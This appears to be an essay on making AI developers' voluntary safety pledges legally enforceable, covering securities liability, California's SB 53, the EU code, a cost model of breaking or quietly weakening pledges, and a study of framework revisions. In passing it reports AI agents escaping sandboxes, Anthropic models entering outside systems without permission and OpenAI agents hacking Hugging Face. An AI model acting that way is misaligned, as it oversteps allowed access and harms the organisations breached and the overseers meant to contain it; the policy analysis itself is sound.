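Boeing's statement was less precise than any of these. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing had already decided internally that the plane's flight-control software posed a safety problem and was planning to change it. Without that decision, the statement might have been ordinary boasting. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC had an advantage over private investors because it charged Boeing and Muilenburg under rules that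 require only negligence.

A number or a defined scope helps, because a court can compare the statement with records. But the Boeing settlement suggests that what the company knew matters about as much as how it worded the statement. A broad reassurance becomes much riskier when a company gives it in answer to a specific worry and has evidence that the worry is justified. OpenAI's alleged assurances about sandboxes and monitoring would look worse if the company made any of them after its staff had seen agents escape.

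### What changes when AI developers sell shares

Anthropic filed an amended registration statement with the SEC on 10 November 2026, a document companies need before selling shares to the public. OpenAI is reportedly planning a public offering in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain. Until now, investors in these companies have mostly been large funds and technology companies that could negotiate their own protections and ask questions directly. Public shareholders rely much more on what a company publishes.

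The law is also stricter about registration statements than about blog posts or interviews. If a registration statement contains a materially false statement when it takes effect, investors who bought shares under it can recover losses from the company without proving that anyone lied or was careless. Congress created a safe harbour for companies' forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so a developer's statements about its future safety plans have less protection in an initial public offering than they would later. Courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings.

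Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits, warns that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" may be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. The warning discloses a risk without committing Anthropic to reduce it, and its legal purpose is to stop investors from claiming later that they weren't told. But the nonprofits cite it as evidence that Anthropic knows its technology is dangerous. Such a warning can therefore protect a developer from its shareholders while helping other people sue it.

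A warning also protects a company less if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had misused some. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states let investors sue over this. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case in 2024 without deciding it. Anthropic's models have already entered outside organisations' systems without permission, so a statement that this might happen would be risky unless the company also disclosed the past incidents.

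A developer that put the sample pledge in a registration statement would be making a promise specific enough to test. If it already planned to release its next high-risk model without a report, investors would have a strong argument that the statement was false when made. If it changed its mind a year later, the original statement would have been true, and investors would need to find a later false statement, such as an annual report that still described the practice as company policy.

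Investors would also need to show a loss. News that a developer had skipped a safeguards report might barely move its share price, and might even raise it if skipping the report let the developer release before a competitor. Massey, BP, Vale and Boeing faced these claims only after people had died and the shares had fallen. Money from an investor suit goes to shareholders, so the people the safety promise was meant to protect have to bring their own cases.

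## How legal force changes what developers promise

The main objection to any method of attaching legal consequences to voluntary safety promises is that companies worried about lawsuits can protect themselves by making fewer promises. There is some precedent for this, as Google dropped its fact-checking commitments shortly before the EU disinformation code gained legal status. AI developers have also weakened many of their safety commitments since 2024, but they mostly cite competition rather than legal risk as the reason.

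### When a company keeps, breaks or weakens a pledge

Suppose a developer has made the sample pledge, to publish a safeguards report before releasing any high-risk model, and now has such a model ready. It has three options:

- It can keep the pledge, at a cost of C for the staff time and the delay.
- It can break the pledge, at an expected cost of d × e × F. Here d is the chance that the authorities find out, e is the chance that they then win a penalty, and F is the fine.
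- It can weaken the pledge before the release, at a cost of R, the value of the reputation that the stricter pledge had earned.

A company that cares only about money will keep, break or weaken its pledge, depending on which costs least. A larger fine makes breaking the pledge more expensive, but the company may respond by weakening the pledge if that costs less than keeping it.

This example uses hypothetical figures for a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion and a pledge worth $50 million to its reputation. The authorities have a 50% chance of discovering a breach and then a 40% chance of winning a penalty, so the expected penalty is a fifth of the fine. With a $1 million cap like SB 53's, the expected penalty is $0.2 million. With the EU maximum fine of 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for this developer, it is $120 million. The table compares a basic report that costs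 $30 million with a more thorough one that costs $80 million.

| Report | Fine | Keep | Break | Weaken | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1 million | $30m | $0.2m | $50m | Break |
| Basic | 3% of turnover | $30m | $120m | $50m | Keep |
| Thorough | $1 million | $80m | $0.2m | $50m | Break |
| Thorough | 3% of turnover | $80m | $120m | $50m | Weaken |

With the $1 million cap, the company breaks both pledges, even if it is certain to be caught and fined. With the larger fine, it keeps the cheap pledge and drops the expensive one. The objection therefore holds for promises that cost more than they earn in goodwill, but a serious fine makes a company keep the others. In this example, the fine must exceed $150 million, or 0.75% of turnover, to make breaking the cheap pledge cost more than keeping it.

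The 3% fine is a maximum, and the Commission can impose it only for breaking the AI Act. A Californian court might count several violations, which could bring the total above $1 million. Getting caught can also damage a company's reputation, even without a fine. If exposure would cost this developer its $50 million of goodwill, the expected cost of breaking the cheap pledge is about $25 million under the $1 million cap, nearly as much as the cost of keeping it.

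Weakening a pledge may also cost less than the table shows, because a company loses goodwill only if people notice the change. If only 30% of the goodwill is at risk, weakening costs $15 million and becomes the cheapest option under the 3% fine, even for the basic report. A large fine could therefore encourage companies to weaken their frameworks quietly.

### Frameworks before and after the new laws

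*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced about 700 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks between October 2024 and July 2026. It found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The table gives the counts for seven of the revisions.

| Revision | Date | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
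|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The 75% figure excludes new commitments. If every addition counts as an improvement, slightly less than half of all changes weakened the frameworks. But a promise to write a new report doesn't make up for a deleted promise to pause, so neither figure measures how strict a framework is overall. Zhu also used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding and for all the checks on it, which could bias a study of Anthropic and its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also points out that a company may simplify its public document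 while strengthening its internal practices, or do the reverse.

Weakening did not become more common once the laws arrived, which suggests that legal force was not the main cause. In revisions published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 78% of changes weakened a commitment, compared with 72% afterwards. Splitting the revisions at July 2025, when the EU code appeared, gives 87% before and 70% after. There are too few revisions to show that the laws helped, but companies were clearly loosening their frameworks before anyone could fine them for a breach.

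Many of these changes were hard to spot. Eight revisions came with some explanation from the company, but these explanations omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Counting both omissions and vague descriptions, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The difference came from the vague descriptions, since companies omitted weakenings and strengthenings at about the same rate. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write these explanations may just be more eager to describe what they have added.

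### Vaguer limits and a slower timetable

Some commitments lost the details that would make them enforceable. One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework had covered models that substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 the company replaced that example with "historical rates" and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Without the number, outsiders will find it much harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

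xAI's revision fits the objection better. Its framework had barred the release of any model that lied at least half the time on an honesty test, the limit it had faced criticism for exceeding in 2025. It kept that limit in the version it published two days before SB 53 took effect. In June 2026 it replaced the number with general criteria for acceptable risk. Zhu found no explanation from xAI, so its reasons are unknown. SB 53 requires a published justification for a material modification but doesn't define the term.

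Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the timetable with its regulatory obligations. SB 53 and the EU code both call for a yearly review. The change is small, but it is the clearest case of a company lowering a promise to match the legal minimum.

### Promises that depend on competitors

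OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That September, Google DeepMind also began comparing its models with competitors' when deciding on deployment. The argument for both changes is that holding back one model does little good when customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if every developer adopts such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

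Anthropic made the biggest change of this kind in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions implied that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It now promises to delay a highly capable model for this reason only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The company also moved a demanding standard for protecting model weights from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match a competitor's better ones if the cost was comparable.

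Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: its tests could not settle whether some models had crossed its danger thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

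Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had been pushing for it for about a year, since well before SB 53 became law. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the old pledge distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced the company to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

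Critics replied that the pressure was the whole purpose of the pledge. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He objected to the idea that Anthropic could change the conditions whenever it liked: "That's not how commitments work." The old policy had an escape clause in case competitors fell short, but it was in a footnote. Williams and Freund agree that the company let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. They still prefer an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure, though they worry other developers will use the change as an excuse.

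Fear of a fine explains little of this, because Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework defines levels of risk but, according to Gallagher, attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law seems to have influenced where Anthropic and OpenAI put their promises more than how many they made. That supports part of the objection, because the promises they can most easily be fined for breaking are the less demanding ones.

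### Commitments that became stricter

The EU code requires developers to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its main framework in April 2025, but its legal document covers manipulation. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold two months after the EU published the code, and Anthropic added early risk levels for manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026. Google DeepMind presented its addition as a product of its own research, and OpenAI's treatment is still thin. Even so, three signatories added a subject that the code required, which suggests that compulsory topics can at least widen what a framework covers.

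Other additions went beyond any legal duty. Anthropic's new policy requires a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and a public roadmap of safety goals. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic that they will work anyway, though he calls this an open question. In his experience, staff acted on the old policy mainly because everyone at the company knew that a goal was public and had the leadership's support, so people resisted anything that endangered it. If he is right, a public goal can change what a company does without the threat of a fine.

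OpenAI tightened its practices after its agents hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) California was investigating OpenAI by then, so the law's effect is hard to separate from the incident's.

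### What the drafters of the EU code and SB 53 gave up

Developers can also weaken their future obligations by lobbying while officials write the rules. The second draft of the EU code, from December 2024, included indicators for measuring whether companies kept their commitments. The third draft dropped the indicators. It also made it optional to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which every signatory with a systemic-risk model previously had to assess. The final code had 12 commitments, down from 18 in the third draft, partly because some were merged.

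California's legislature narrowed SB 53 to answer its opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Among other changes, it:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
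- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- replaced public disclosure of risks from internal use with confidential summaries for the state;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

The lower penalty attracts the most criticism but probably matters least for the biggest companies. In the hypothetical example, a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $2 million, still far less than the $30 million report. Losing the audits made breaches harder to find. Within a year, the narrower definition of an incident helped keep the Hugging Face hack outside the reporting rule.

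### Why some developers want stricter laws

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all of the EU code. This is only limited evidence that companies will make binding promises, because the AI Act binds them whether or not they sign. It does suggest that developers will accept detailed commitments when refusing them would create extra work without freeing them from legal obligations.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. According to The Next Web, it was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

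Sceptics had reasons to doubt OpenAI's motives. The company made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and it did not say whether it would monitor models in training if the law stayed the same. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, wrote that companies couldn't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". A Business Insider journalist suggested that OpenAI was also advertising how powerful its unreleased models were.

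The request still makes commercial sense. Much of the cost of a safety promise is business lost to competitors that haven't made it. Suppose $60 million of the thorough report's $80 million cost comes from losing customers to a faster rival. If a law required every developer to publish such a report, the cost would fall to about $20 million, and the 3% fine would be enough to make the company comply. OpenAI had already taken on expensive monitoring, so a law that made its competitors do the same would help it.

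A few months after dropping its own pledge to pause, Anthropic proposed that the federal government test advanced models and be able to block or reverse their deployment. OpenAI had published a federal plan eight days earlier that gave the evaluator no such power, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Developers may therefore resist a penalty for breaking their own promises but support a rule that binds everyone, though proposing one commits them to little until a legislature takes it up.

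### Whether liability discourages honesty about risk

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Critics worry that cautious lawyers will respond by telling executives to stop discussing the subject. A researcher who might have mentioned an alarming test result in an interview could keep quiet, and the public would know less.

The main reply is that the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception, which the legislature added during drafting, should protect a researcher who gives an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong. Large developers also can't stay completely silent, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for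 five years. The exception does less to encourage openness in interviews and blog posts, where the safest legal advice is still to say nothing. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers have become quieter since January 2026.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic points to a more serious problem. If a high risk rating triggers an expensive duty, a company has a reason to find that its model falls just below the threshold. The good-faith exception can't fix this, because staff may sincerely believe the convenient answer. Companies don't always give in to this pressure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, which required stronger safeguards under its own framework. Duties that a company can meet at a reasonable cost probably distort its judgement less than a duty to stop work.

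### Minimum content, audits and limits on weakening

A legal minimum standard is the most direct answer to safety frameworks that promise little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that a developer could satisfy SB 53 by writing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A minimum would stop companies from weakening their promises below a certain level. The drawback is that a company already above the minimum may lower its promises to that level, as Microsoft's longer review cycle shows. The minimum also has to keep up with the technology, so the group wants a federal agency to be able to update it.

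Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do than something no one has tried. If companies keep ambitious practices out of their frameworks for fear of penalties, legislators will have fewer examples to copy. This is a good reason to let companies experiment with such practices in a voluntary document, as long as the legal one contains more than the bare minimum.

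Outside audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, make a breach more likely to be discovered. Suppose that, in the hypothetical example, an auditor raises the chance of discovery from 50% to 90% and publishes the result. The expected fine under a $1 million cap is still trivial, but the expected reputational loss rises from $25 million to $45 million, so keeping the $30 million pledge becomes the cheapest option. Audits can therefore make up for small fines if the public sees the findings, but not for a weak framework. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the framework is so easy to follow.

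SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework but not to list what it changed. In the revisions that Zhu studied, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest revision. This reform would take little work and make it much harder to weaken commitments unnoticed. The EU could adopt it sooner, since signatories already send each new version to the AI Office within five business days.

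A stricter rule would forbid companies from weakening their frameworks without official approval. That would protect existing promises, but it would make companies more reluctant to offer new ones, especially about models they don't yet understand. A notice period is a better compromise. If a developer had to announce a weaker rule 60 days before relying on it, it couldn't delete the sample pledge and release its high-risk model the next day. It could still wait out the 60 days, but it could probably write the report in that time.
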